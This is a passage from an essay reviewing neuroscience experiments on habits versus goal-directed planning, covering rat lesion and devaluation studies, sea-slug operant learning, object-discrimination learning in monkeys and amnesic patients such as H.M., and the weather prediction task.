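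The comparison between the levers is flawed because their schedules differed. The rats spent 15 sessions on an interval schedule with the first lever before switching to a ratio schedule, but worked only on ratio schedules with the second. The undamaged rats may have become habitual on the first lever because of the interval schedule rather than the extra practice. This does not affect the comparison between groups of rats, since every group had the same schedules.

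The damage in these rats came before training. When researchers instead damaged the prelimbic cortex after rats had learned to press, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, likewise concluded that the region is needed only temporarily. It seems to help the rat learn which action leads to which food, and other regions can then hold that knowledge. The experiments with damage before training are therefore more useful as tests of stored deliberation, because those rats probably never acquired the knowledge that planning would have used.

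One of those other regions is the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the upper striatum. In 2005 Henry Yin and colleagues trained rats to press two levers, each for a different food, and damaged the rear of this region either before or after training. Either way, the rats could still press for food, but they did not adjust their choice of lever when one of the foods lost its value.

### Rats that never formed the habit

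The year before, the same laboratory had damaged the outer part of the upper striatum. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press for sucrose on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. They then made some of the rats ill after eating sucrose and gave the others harmless saline injections. The illness made rats eat less sucrose whether or not they had brain damage. In the test without food, undamaged rats kept pressing even if sucrose had made them ill, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less if it had. A second experiment added rats with dorsomedial damage, which kept pressing just as undamaged rats did.

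Rats with dorsolateral striatum damage still had a plan to act on after training that made undamaged rats act habitually. If planning had taught the habit and then faded, they should have had no plan to fall back on. Yin and colleagues concluded that control returns to the goal-directed system when the habit system is damaged. Killcross and Coutureau's findings in rats with infralimbic damage point the same way. Either these rats still had knowledge that habit would normally have overruled, or habit had never taken control and the knowledge had never faded. Both explanations are compatible with a habit learned by copying the planning system, since that system could keep working while it was being copied.

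Midbrain neurons release dopamine in the dorsal striatum, and much evidence links its release to reward prediction errors. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, destroyed this dopamine supply in rats before extended training. The rats went on adjusting their lever pressing to the value of the food, as rats with dorsolateral lesions had. Direct reinforcement predicts this if dopamine carries the error term, r − V. But the striatum may need dopamine to change its connections at all, in which case a habit copied from the planner would need it too.

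### Lost planning or learned habit?

In the table, "insensitive" describes rats that keep pressing for food they do not want. This behavior can have several causes, which the label does not distinguish. Rats with prelimbic damage might have a habit, or they might be unable to plan and rely on something other than a habit.

Rats with prelimbic damage pressed more as training went on, so something about the experience of pressing for food strengthened the behavior. Their pressing was also no longer controlled by the food's current value, and together these findings meet most of the definition of a habit. In the same tests, rats in every group went to the food tray less often when they had already filled up on the food that belonged to that box. So a rat with prelimbic damage could register that it did not want the sugar and still press the lever for it, as an overtrained healthy rat does. Similarly,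 *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports that after long training mice kept pressing for a devalued reward, although they checked for it and licked less.

It is harder to exclude the possibility that a damaged rat is planning with a very crude model, in which pressing brings food but the type of food is not specified. Filling the rat up with pellets or with sugar would then have the same effect on its pressing, so it would look insensitive in a test that compares the two. Killcross and Coutureau noticed that fullness seemed to reduce pressing in general, and attributed this to a loss of drive, which also weakens habits. A crude planner would show the same drop. Thorndike's cats posed the same problem, because they may have noticed only that licking comes before release.

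The damaged rats show that the habit of pressing can grow, at about the normal speed, without a planner that represents particular outcomes and their current values. The habit could still be distilled from a planner that represents only "press, then food", but that planner would train the same response as the reward does, so it is hard to say what the planner would add.

### Places, lights and turns

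While Dickinson's group worked with levers, Canadian and American researchers used mazes to separate kinds of learning by testing which part of the brain rats need for each task. Several of their results bear on whether one system teaches another.

Mark Packard, Richard Hirsh and Norman White, at McGill University in Montreal, tested rats in a maze with eight arms radiating from a centre. In one task, every arm held food once, so the rat had to remember which arms it had already visited and choose a new one. In a second task, lights marked four arms, chosen afresh each day, and the rat could collect food twice from each. The unlit arms were empty, so the rat only had to go to the light. The researchers reported in 1989 that damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other regions, impaired rats on the first task. Damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal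 striatum, had no effect on the first task but slowed learning of the second.

Rats with fornix damage also learned to go to the light faster than healthy rats did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hippocampus is the teacher, because losing a teacher does not usually speed up learning. In healthy rats, the hippocampus probably interfered by steering them away from arms they had just emptied. The result also counts against the version of offline replay in which the hippocampus trains the striatum by replaying the day's runs while the rat rests, since cutting its connections should then have slowed learning. A planner elsewhere in the brain could still have helped.

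Robert McDonald and White added a task in 1993. They confined a rat sometimes to a lit arm and sometimes to a dark one, with food in only one of them, and later let it choose where to spend its time. Damage to the amygdala eliminated the preference for the arm that had held food, but did not affect learning to go to the light or remembering arms. Damage to the hippocampal system or the dorsal striatum impaired only the task that Packard's group had already linked with that region. This is good evidence that three systems learn in parallel, each from its own part of the same experience.

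In the best-known maze experiment, in 1996, Packard and James McGaugh trained rats in a cross-shaped maze, always starting them from the same arm and putting the food in the same side arm. On days 8 and 16 they started the rats from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned where the food was would now turn the other way to reach that place, while a rat that had learned a turn would repeat it and end up in the wrong arm. Most rats went to the place on day 8, but by day 16 most repeated the turn.

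Before each of these tests, the researchers injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus of some of the rats. On day 8, rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference for either answer, which suggests that the learned turn was not yet strong enough to control their choice. On day 16, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still knew where the food was and went to the right place, although by then most rats without the drug were making the turn instead.

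This closely resembles the pattern with levers and allows the same two readings. The striatum may have copied the turn that the hippocampus kept choosing, or the reward may have trained the turn directly while the hippocampus controlled behavior. Packard and McGaugh's design separates the place from the turn only at the test. On each training run both led to the same food, so either process would have trained the same turn. Turning the same way at the test also doesn't show that the rat would do so for food it did not want, since it could remember "turn left for food" and use that as a plan.

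### The hippocampus is not the planner for levers

Rats need the inner part of the striatum for planning, so the two sets of experiments do not show a simple split, with planning in the hippocampus and habits in the striatum. Corbit and Balleine (2000), in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested whether rats also need the hippocampus for planning. They damaged the dorsal hippocampus of rats and trained them to press two levers, each for a different food. When the researchers devalued one food, the rats pressed less for it, just as undamaged rats did.

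The same rats failed another test, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter gives one of the foods for free as well as for pressing, so that pressing no longer makes that food more likely. Healthy rats then press less on the lever for that food, but Corbit and Balleine's rats did not. Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine (2002), in *Sensitivity to Instrumental Contingency Degradation Is Mediated by the Entorhinal Cortex*, later traced this failure mostly to the entorhinal cortex, which lies beside the hippocampus, and to its fibres that pass through the hippocampus. An electrical lesion cuts such fibres as well as killing the neurons around them.

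Twenty years later, Bradfield, Leung and colleagues found in *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus* that the hippocampus does matter for devaluation, but only briefly. They trained rats on two levers for one or two days and tested them the next day with part of the hippocampus switched off. The rats pressed both levers equally, although they had just filled up on the food from one of them. Switching off the same part made no difference after four or five more days of training, or in rats that had only the first day or two of training and then waited a week.

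Bradfield and colleagues think the hippocampus ties the new knowledge to the place where the rat learned it. Undamaged rats tested in a different box the day after a short training also failed to adjust their pressing. A week later, they adjusted it in either box. This comparison rests on 26 rats in four groups, so it is less secure than the lesion results. Corbit and Balleine probably saw no effect because they had trained their rats for several days.

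These results complicate the use of amnesic patients as a test of stored deliberation. If people are like rats here, someone with a damaged hippocampus might still learn over several days what an action leads to, and use that knowledge to choose, even though he cannot recall the sessions. A patient's failure to remember his training would then be weaker evidence that a planning system had not contributed to his learning. Memory tests measure what a patient can report, whereas the devaluation test measures whether knowledge guides choice. Because rats cannot report what they know, nobody knows whether what they learn about a lever corresponds to the declarative knowledge that H.M. lost.

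### A sea slug and a single neuron

Rats have so many brain regions that someone who thinks habits are distilled from planning can always suggest another region that might do the planning. This is much harder to argue for *Aplysia*, a large sea slug with about 20,000 neurons, many of which researchers can recognise individually from one slug to the next. Clusters of neurons called the buccal ganglia drive its biting movements.

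Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002), in *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, implanted electrodes on the nerve that normally carries signals from a sea slug's gullet when it swallows food. They stimulated this nerve whenever the slug bit, so its nervous system received a sign of food although it had eaten nothing. Each slug had a partner that was stimulated at the same moments, whatever the partner was doing. After the stimulation ended, the slugs stimulated for biting bit more than their partners and more than slugs that had received no stimulation. The difference was still there 24 hours later.

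The first slug and its partner received the same number of stimulations, so stimulation alone could not have made the first slug bite more. Only the link between biting and stimulation differed, and direct reinforcement requires that link.

A neuron called B51 fires in a long burst when the slug makes a swallowing type of bite, and the researchers found that it was easier to set off after training. They then removed the neuron from other slugs, grew it in a dish and triggered bursts in it. When they followed each burst with a puff of dopamine, the neuron changed in much the same way as it had in the trained slugs. No other brain region could have passed this change on to the isolated neuron, and the only record of earlier bursts was in its own chemistry.

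*Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning* (2022) reports that the learning also occurs in ganglia isolated from the rest of the slug. In seven preparations, researchers stimulated a dopamine-rich nerve each time the ganglia produced the pattern that would have driven a bite that takes in food. Seven partner preparations received the same stimulation regardless of their own patterns. The rewarded pattern's rate rose by a median of 0.27 a minute in the first group and 0.10 in the partners. The rates of other patterns changed by about the same small amount in both groups (0.10 and 0.07). With seven pairs the evidence is modest (p = 0.03), but it agrees with what Brembs and colleagues saw in whole slugs.

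It is hard to see how a dish of ganglia, or a single neuron, could contain a planner. So the claim that every cached policy is distilled from deliberation is false if it covers all animals and if a change in how often an animal bites counts as a policy. That is a weak sense of "policy", because the slugs already bit spontaneously and only became more likely to do so, without learning a new action or when to use one. No one tested whether they would keep biting for a reward that had lost its value, so they were not shown to have a habit by the definition used for rats. A defender of the stored-deliberation view can reasonably reply that the claim is only about creatures that deliberate, and slugs provide no evidence about how a planner and a habit work together in an animal that has both.

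## 1984 to 2005: the same object-choice task in monkeys and in amnesic patients

Monkeys and people do deliberate, so a defender of the stored-deliberation view cannot dismiss evidence from them as he can evidence from sea slugs. For more than 50 years researchers have tested both on much the same task, called concurrent discrimination. The experimenter pairs up junk objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, and chooses one object in each pair to be the right one throughout. He shows the pairs one at a time in mixed order, varying which side the right object is on. A monkey that moves the right object finds food under it, and a person finds a coin or the word "correct".

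No one can deduce that a sponge is the correct choice over a toy boat, but anyone who remembers the last trial with that pair can choose correctly on the next one, and healthy people do this. Clark and Squire, in *Similarity in Form and Function of the Hippocampus*, describe a common version with eight pairs, each shown five times a day. People score over 80 per cent after a day or two, and the better they can describe the objects, the higher they score. So in healthy people declarative memory supplies the right choice, and any habit forming alongside it is trained on correct choices almost from the start.

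### Monkeys that forget objects but learn to choose them

The monkey research grew out of H.M.'s case. Scoville went to Montreal and performed the same operation on monkeys, but the monkeys could still learn tasks that looked much like the ones H.M. failed. In 1974 David Gaffan suggested that researchers were using the wrong tests and needed ones modelled on those amnesic people fail. He showed a monkey an object once, waited, then presented it beside a new one and gave the monkey food for choosing the familiar object. Monkeys with a damaged fornix could do this after 10 seconds but did badly after 70.

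Mortimer Mishkin, at the US National Institute of Mental Health, used a version of the task in which the monkey had to choose the new object. In 1978 he removed the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex beneath them from some monkeys, and those monkeys did very badly after a wait of a minute or two. This was the first convincing animal model of H.M.'s amnesia.

In 1984, Malamut, Saunders and Mishkin trained monkeys with this kind of damage on 20 pairs of objects, showing each pair only once a day. Although these monkeys lose track of an object within two minutes, they learned over several days which object in each pair had food under it, at the same rate as undamaged monkeys. In experiments of this type, both groups reach 90 per cent correct in fewer than 300 trials, or fewer than 15 showings of each pair.

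Mishkin concluded that the brain has a memory system and a separate habit system. In his account, habits rest on "automatic connections between a stimulus and a response" and involve no knowledge, which is close to Thorndike's idea of a bond. He located them in the neostriatum (the caudate nucleus and putamen). If he was right, the stored-deliberation view has a serious problem, because the monkeys' habits formed at the normal speed after they had lost the memory system that, on that view, trains habits.

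His laboratory looked for the habit system partly by elimination. Area TE, in the lower temporal lobe, is the last purely visual stage of object processing and sends its output to several other regions. Fernandez-Ruiz, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Visual habit formation in monkeys with neurotoxic lesions of the ventrocaudal neostriatum*, recall that removing TE had impaired learning with one trial a day, but removing the medial temporal lobe or a frontal region that receives signals from TE had not. They therefore damaged another of TE's targets, the tail of the caudate nucleus and the putamen just above it, and the monkeys then learned very poorly.

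Teng and colleagues, in Squire's group in San Diego, had found a similar result a year earlier with eight pairs and several trials a day. Monkeys with hippocampal damage learned at the normal rate, but monkeys that had also lost the tail of the caudate were severely impaired. Earlier, several laboratories had found that medial temporal damage slowed learning on versions with many trials a day. Buffalo and colleagues argued in 1998 that the surgeons had accidentally damaged TE, and that this alone could explain the slowing.

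Gaffan argued that all these monkeys were learning associations between objects and food, not habits. He thought the damaged monkeys learned the pairs but failed the one-trial tests because the two tasks make different demands on identifying objects. He also thought visual associations reach behaviour by a path through the striatum, so striatal damage would block that path without destroying a separate store of habits. Steven Wise objected in 1996 that researchers had emphasised small deficits after striatal damage and ignored how much the monkeys still learned. The severe impairments found a few years later partly answer Wise's objection but not Gaffan's, since a blocked path can also produce a severe impairment.

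Gaffan's group also produced a result that does not fit a simple version of Mishkin's theory, in which habits do not need the medial temporal lobe. In *Impairment of Visual Object-Discrimination Learning After Perirhinal Cortex Ablation*, Buckley and Gaffan (1997) taught eight monkeys 20 pairs of coloured shapes on a touch screen, with one trial per pair a day. They then removed the perirhinal cortex, a part of the medial temporal lobe, from three of them, and those three were severely impaired. Gaffan's group thought that the perirhinal cortex helps monkeys identify objects, and Buckley and Gaffan (1998) tested this idea in *Perirhinal Cortex Ablation Impairs Visual Object Identification*, using three monkeys without a perirhinal cortex and three normal ones. An animal that cannot tell objects apart will learn badly by any method, so the 1997 result is weaker evidence against a habit system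 than it first appears.

Gaffan's view matters here because a monkey that has learned "sponge, then food" could be planning with a very crude model, as Thorndike's cats could. Devaluation could reveal this, though the monkey's rate of learning would not. If different objects covered different foods, and a monkey full of peanuts stopped choosing the objects that covered peanuts, it would have been using knowledge of the outcome all along.

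### Three experiments with H.M.

People with amnesia did not perform like Mishkin's monkeys. In the 1980s several groups found that they learned the pairs more slowly than healthy people, or not at all, and Squire and colleagues proposed that people learn this task only by consciously memorising it. H.M. was a good test of this proposal because he had almost no ability to memorise consciously. Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, gave him the task three times, when he was 69 and 70.

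They used ten pairs of household objects, such as scissors and a key, or a candle and a pen. A curtain rose, H.M. pointed to one of the two objects, and the experimenter lifted it. If H.M. was right, he kept the dime underneath. If he was wrong, the experimenter showed him the dime under the other object. He did six blocks of ten trials a day, an hour or two apart, for six days, 360 trials in all. In case he already preferred some of the objects, the researchers had him choose once from each pair an hour before training and made the object he had not chosen the right one.

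He did not learn the task, averaging 60.0 per cent correct on the first day and 50.0 per cent, the level expected from guessing, on the last. Six healthy people of his age improved from 46.7 per cent in their first block to 90.0 per cent in their sixth, all within one day.

Pointing might not be enough to form a habit, if a habit links the sight of an object to a movement towards it. In the second experiment, four months later, H.M. had to reach out and push the object aside, as monkeys do. This time his average score rose from 41.7 per cent on the first day to 61.7 per cent on the sixth, and the upward slope was statistically significant (p < 0.04). Five healthy people all had perfect scores by their eighth block.

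This is weak evidence of learning. H.M.'s 61.7 per cent was 37 right out of 60, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 20. He also started below 50 per cent, perhaps because the researchers had just made his favourites the wrong answers, so part of the rise may have come from his preferences fading.

The third experiment, six months later, repeated the second over seven days but did not reproduce the rise. H.M. went from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent. A second patient, P.N., a 62-year-old woman whose amnesia was about as severe as his, went from 36.7 to 46.7 per cent over six days. Neither slope differed reliably from zero.

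In the first two experiments, H.M. said he picked the object on the opposite side from last time, or the one he would most like to own. By the third day of the last experiment, he was choosing whichever object he thought more useful, though he changed his mind about which that was from block to block. Hood and colleagues told him to follow his "gut feeling", but he mostly went on as before. He might have formed a habit and overruled it by reasoning, but he did no better on blocks for which he reported no strategy, and P.N., who just guessed, learned nothing either.

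At the end of the third experiment, Hood and colleagues showed H.M. each object beside a near copy, such as a red toothbrush beside a green one, and asked which he had seen before. He had scored 55 per cent on this test before the training. An hour after the training he scored 65, and in three further tests the next day he scored 75, 90 and 90, although nobody told him whether he was right. P.N. stayed at 50. So H.M.'s brain had registered what the objects looked like, but not which of them had dimes under them.

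Hood and colleagues concluded that the task in its usual form does not work as a measure of habit in people. They considered whether humans had lost, during evolution, the habit system that monkeys have, but thought this unlikely.

### E.P. and G.P.

Bayley, Frascino and Squire, in San Diego, trained two patients for much longer. E.P. and G.P. had large medial temporal lobe lesions from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection, and essentially no declarative memory for new events. The men worked on eight pairs of objects in 40-trial sessions about twice a week. They picked up an object and turned it over to see whether "correct" or "incorrect" was printed underneath.

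Four healthy people learned the task within three sessions. E.P. improved from 45 to 85 per cent in 36 sessions over 18 weeks, and G.P. from 55 to 92.5 per cent in 28 sessions over 14 weeks.

At the start of each day, the researchers asked the men what they remembered of earlier visits. The men could never describe the objects, what they had done with them, or the instructions. Yet as the weeks passed, they would pick up one of the two objects and turn it over without being told to, much as H.M. had reached for the robot's handle. Franz (2005), in *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows*, reports that when the men began to choose correctly, they wondered aloud how they were doing it.

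Five days after training ended, the researchers put all 16 objects on a table together. They explained that some had always been correct, and asked each man to separate those from the rest. Healthy people did this easily, but E.P. and G.P. both failed. Immediately afterwards the researchers presented the usual pairs again, and both men did well, though they now said which object they chose instead of reaching for it. Seventeen days later they failed the sorting again, but when the researchers brought back the pairs without instructions, they scored 95 and 100 per cent.

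Squire had not expected this because he thought people's efforts to remember consciously would dominate their performance, as he explains in BioEd Online's *humans learn without explicit thought*. Hood and colleagues had offered the same explanation as one of their reasons for H.M.'s failure.

### Why they succeeded where H.M. failed

E.P. first reached 95 per cent in a session after 1,200 trials, and G.P. after 1,040. H.M. never did more than 420 trials in one experiment. The relative difference is even larger in trials per pair, because H.M. had ten pairs to learn and the other two had eight.

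| Learner | Pairs | Trials | Looks at each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, one trial per pair a day | 20 | under 300 | under 15 | 90% correct |
| H.M., first experiment | 10 | 360 | 36 | 50.0% on the last day |
| H.M., second experiment | 10 | 360 | 36 | 61.7% on the last day |
| H.M., third experiment | 10 | 420 | 42 | 46.7% on the last day |
| P.N. | 10 | 360 | 36 | 46.7% on the last day |
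| G.P. | 8 | 1,040 | 130 | first session at 95% |
| E.P. | 8 | 1,200 | 150 | first session at 95% |

If H.M. had learned as fast as E.P. or G.P., and if learning were linear (a simplification), he would have gained 8 to 10 percentage points after seeing each pair 36 times. Chance alone moves a 60-trial score by 6 or 7 points from day to day, so a week of testing could not reliably have shown a gain of that size. Across the four runs by H.M. and P.N., the average gain from first day to last was about 7 points, which is close to the prediction but also too close to zero for me to draw a conclusion from it.

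H.M.'s three experiments can't simply be added together, because the right answers did not stay the same. The experiments used the same ten pairs for a total of 1,140 trials, more than G.P. needed, but before each one the researchers made whichever object H.M. picked the wrong one. If he had carried over a habit of picking the sponge, he would have picked it in this preliminary choice, and it would then have been wrong for the next six days. Hood and colleagues were not worried about learning carrying over between experiments, because H.M. remembered nothing from one visit to the next. That is a good reason to expect no conscious memory of the earlier sessions, but a habit, which is what they were looking for, could still have carried over.

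They had their own argument against counting trials. Squire and colleagues had once given amnesic patients a version of the task for 20 days and found no significant learning. At 40 trials a day, however, that would be 800 trials, fewer than G.P. needed.

The patients' brain damage may also have differed in a way that affected learning. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate*, a review of the region that Teng and colleagues tested, stresses how close the tail of the caudate lies to the hippocampus. If Scoville's operation had also injured the tail of the caudate, H.M. would have had damage like that of Teng's slowest monkeys. Such an injury does not easily explain the result for P.N., who had the same disease as E.P. and G.P. but learned nothing in 360 trials. She had also once been short of oxygen, which may have caused further damage, but the simpler explanation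 is that she stopped training after six days.

The spacing of practice is harder to dismiss. H.M. did his 360 trials within a week, whereas E.P. and G.P. practised over months, with many nights' sleep between sessions. Monkeys seem to benefit a lot from spacing. With one trial per pair a day, they need fewer than 15 trials per pair. In three studies that gave several trials a day on a smaller set of pairs, normal monkeys took 330, 456 and 530 trials on average, which is at least 33 trials per pair even if each set had ten pairs. The comparison is rough because the criterion in those studies was 97.5 per cent correct instead of 90. To separate spacing from the number of trials, someone would have to give a patient like P.N. over a thousand trials within a few weeks.

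In the same three studies, monkeys with medial temporal damage took 902, 1,426 and 1,100 trials, similar to the numbers for E.P. and G.P. The similarity is a coincidence if Buffalo and colleagues are right about the accidental damage to TE.

More trials also do not explain why monkeys learn much faster than the two men when they see each pair once a day. Gaffan pointed out that people have seen toothbrushes and sponges elsewhere, so they have to learn that this toothbrush is correct in this room, and that the medial temporal lobe is important for memory of context. Monkeys have presumably never seen a toothbrush before. H.M.'s preference for useful objects fits this explanation quite well.

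### What the two men had learned

E.P. and G.P. can't have learned by planning from what they remembered of earlier sessions, at least not in any form they could report. Nobody told them which objects were correct. Within a session they could still hold the last few results in mind, so short-term memory may have helped them.

Results from rats with hippocampal damage suggested that a patient may know more than he can say. The sorting test partly guards against this possibility. If E.P. had known that the sponge was a correct object, in a form he could use but not describe, he could have used that knowledge to put the sponge on the correct side of the table. He could not do this, although he chose correctly when shown the pairs minutes later. However, sorting is harder for a man with amnesia, because he has to keep in mind what he is sorting by.

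The men had clearly learned a cached policy. Given a pair, they made the right choice weeks later, without instructions and without being able to say why. The kind of policy is less clear. They had not simply learned to reach, despite the remark that "the hand goes for it", because they did equally well when they spoke their choice. Nor had each object just acquired a value, as Gaffan's account might suggest, because then they should have been able to sort the objects by how good they seemed, and they could not. The learning worked only when they had to choose between two objects in front of them.

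Bayley and colleagues gave no food or money as feedback, only a printed word. "Correct" can reasonably be called a reward, since people like to be right, but it also indicates which object to pick next time. E.P. was right less than half the time at the start, so a system that learned only by copying his choices should have strengthened mostly mistakes. The feedback must therefore have affected his learning, either directly or through what he briefly remembered.

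We don't know whether this was a habit in the sense used for rats, because nobody devalued the outcome. Bayley and colleagues called it a habit because the men learned it slowly, used it rigidly and were not aware of it. An experimenter could have tested for a habit in the stricter sense by asking E.P. to find the objects marked "incorrect" and seeing whether he still reached for the others.

The experiment had only two patients, E.P. and G.P. Nobody seems to have repeated it in full with others, and Clark and Squire still relied on these two when they reviewed the evidence on whether people learn the way the monkeys do.

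## 1994 to 2008: the weather prediction task

Healthy people had a large advantage over E.P. and G.P. because they could remember which object in each pair was correct. In 1994 Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck published a task in which such memories should help much less, so that people with and without declarative memory might learn it in the same way.

The person plays a weather forecaster, using four cards that bear circles, diamonds, squares or triangles. On each trial a computer shows one, two or three of the cards, which gives 14 possible combinations, and the person presses a key for sun or rain. A sun or a rain cloud then appears above the cards, with a smiling or frowning face, and the score goes up or down by a point. The cards predict the weather imperfectly. In the 1994 version, the four cards were followed by sun on 75, 57, 43 and 25 per cent of the trials in which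 they appeared. Gluck's group and others later changed the figures to 80, 60, 40 and 20, which makes the task slightly easier.

Researchers count an answer as correct if it names the likelier weather for the cards shown, even if the other weather follows. For example, the strong sun card might appear alone and the person might answer sun, only for a rain cloud to come up. The person sees a frown and loses a point, but the researchers score the answer as correct. They leave out two combinations, the two strong cards together and the two weak cards together, because sun and rain are then equally likely. In the later version, someone who always chose the likelier weather would score 100 per cent, although their forecasts would come true on only 83 per cent of trials.

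Remembering single trials can help a person predict the weather, though Knowlton and her colleagues reasoned that it would help little because the same cards can bring sun now and rain later. *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues, 1996) reports how often each combination of cards appeared and how often it brought sun. On those figures, a person who remembered the last weather for each combination and predicted it again would be correct on about 79 per cent of the trials that count. But the most common combinations come back after seven or eight trials on average, and the rarest after thirty, so a patient who forgets within a minute could rarely do this.

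### One error shared among the cards

The prediction-error rule for V needs a change here, because several cards can be shown together but only one weather outcome follows. Gluck and Gordon Bower, a psychologist at Stanford, had already proposed the change in the 1980s. Each card has a weight, positive if it points to sun and negative if it points to rain, and the forecast is the sum of the weights of the cards shown. Sun counts as +1 and rain as −1. The error is the weather's value minus the forecast, and the weight of every card shown changes by the learning rate times this shared error.

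Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and, after some practice, the computer shows squares, triangles and diamonds. The forecast is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.40, a mild expectation of sun. If sun follows, the error is 0.60 and each card's weight rises by 0.06. If rain follows, the error is −1.40 and each weight falls by 0.14.

| Card | Weight before | After sun | After rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (strong sun) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
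| Triangles (weak sun) | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Diamonds (weak rain) | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| Circles (strong rain), not on show | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Forecast for the three cards | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

On the sunny trial, the diamonds' weight moves towards sun only because that card was present, and later trials have to correct this. Because the cards share the error, a card gains weight only for the part of the outcome that the other cards don't predict. If the squares already had a weight of 1 and the triangles beside them had a weight of 0, a sunny day would not change the triangles' weight.

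The learner keeps four numbers and no record of any trial, which is why researchers expected people with amnesia to manage it. But the rule learns to predict the weather, not a reward. A rat at a lever finds out only whether pressing produced a reward, whereas the forecaster sees the actual weather after every answer. Being told only that an answer was wrong would also reveal the weather, since there are two possible answers. This feedback is sometimes misleading, but it gives the learner an answer on every trial, so good forecasts are weaker evidence for direct reinforcement than a rat's lever pressing.

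### Opposite patterns in two diseases

In 1994 Knowlton, Squire and Gluck reported in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients and controls improved at the same rate, from 50 per cent correct, the level of guessing, to about 65 per cent. The result held in three versions of the task with different cues. After about 50 trials the controls did better than the patients, which the researchers attributed to declarative memory.

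The researchers also tested whether people were just keeping the cards' meanings in mind. In a second experiment they interrupted the testing for five minutes, and both groups still did better afterwards than beginners do. So the patients were not relying on short-term memory to hold what they had learned, although it could still have acted as a teacher while they were learning.

The next experiment added people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine. They had no dementia and could remember the session, but they failed to learn the task. The amnesic patients learned it normally but remembered the session very badly. *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) concluded that the two groups had damage to separate systems that learn in parallel, and that the caudate nucleus and putamen are essential for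 this kind of gradual learning. Patients with frontal lobe damage learned satisfactorily, so poor frontal function alone was unlikely to explain the failure in Parkinson's disease.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If only the amnesic patients had done badly on one test and well on the other, the memory questions might simply have been harder, but a difference in difficulty can't explain why two groups had opposite strengths. The result also counts against the idea that declarative memory teaches the striatum in this task, because the amnesic patients should then have lagged from the start.

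Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that kills cells in the caudate nucleus and putamen, offered another test. Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues gave 150 trials to 13 patients and 12 controls. The controls reached about 70 per cent correct. The patients did not learn measurably and were not reliably above chance even in the last 50 trials. Their scores were unrelated to the severity of their involuntary movements, so clumsiness with the keys is unlikely to explain the failure.

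The same patients learned normally to sort strings of letters by the rules of an artificial grammar, as amnesic patients can, so they had not lost every kind of learning that amnesia spares. But they also answered fewer questions about the session correctly than the controls did, so their impairment was not the exact opposite of amnesia. Five were taking antipsychotic drugs such as Haldol, which blocks dopamine receptors and may itself have slowed their learning.

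Later work also weakened the result for Parkinson's disease. Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007) reviewed the evidence in *Probabilistic categorization* and reported that these patients do learn the task, though significantly more slowly than controls. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004) found in *Role of the Basal Ganglia in Category Learning* that patients tend to rely on a single card throughout, which gives a good score but not the best one. These patients may have trouble learning how much weight to give each card, or trouble giving up a rule that works fairly well.

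### The hippocampus at the start of learning

Russell Poldrack and colleagues scanned healthy people's brains, tracking blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In one version of the task, people made forecasts and got feedback. In another, they memorised cards and weather shown together. Poldrack, Clark and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive memory systems in the human brain*, found that people with more activity in the medial temporal lobe tended to have less in the basal ganglia. The medial temporal lobe was active at the start of forecasting. According to Meeter and colleagues' review, that activity lasted about 15 trials, then fell below its level in the comparison task while activity in the striatum rose.

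This could be one system training the other and then handing over to it, but as with Adams's rats, the order of events does not show that any training took place. The negative correlation suggests competition more than teaching, although a comparison between people is weak evidence about how learning proceeds within one person.

The hippocampus could also help without being a teacher. Gluck and Catherine Myers had proposed that early in training it learns how to represent what is on the screen, and that other regions then learn how to respond. On this account, the hippocampus would help the striatum tell the combinations apart without supplying the right answer. Damage to it would slow amnesic patients' learning even if the habit formed entirely from feedback.

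### Rules of thumb

The four-weights account assumes that people add up the evidence from all the cards. In *How do People Solve the “Weather Prediction” Task?* (2002), Gluck, Shohamy and Myers asked healthy people how they did the task, and several described a much simpler method. The researchers used these reports to define model strategies, then compared each person's answers with those each strategy would produce.

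A player who uses the multi-cue strategy gives the likelier weather for every combination of cards and can score 100 per cent. A one-cue player looks for a single card, answers sun if it is there and rain if it isn't, and can score up to 90 per cent by choosing a strong card. A singleton player knows what each card means when it appears alone and guesses the rest of the time, which gives at most 65 per cent. None of these strategies needs gradual learning. A one-cue player has to discover one fact, and a singleton player four.

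Gluck and colleagues measured how well each strategy's model fitted a person's answers. For each card combination, they squared the difference between how often the person chose sun and how often the model would have. They then added these squares and divided by the sum of the squared numbers of showings, so a score of 0 is a perfect fit. Suppose a strong sun card appears alone nine times and a different combination appears three times. If the model always answers sun for the first and never for the second, while the person answers sun seven times for the first and once for the second, the score is (2² + 1²) ÷ (9² + 3²) = 0.056. Gluck and colleagues accepted the strategy with the lowest score if that score was below 0.1, which classified 59 of 60 people. Most people fitted the singleton strategy in the first 100 trials, and more fitted the one-cue or multi-cue strategy later. What people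 said they were doing did not always match the strategy that fitted best.

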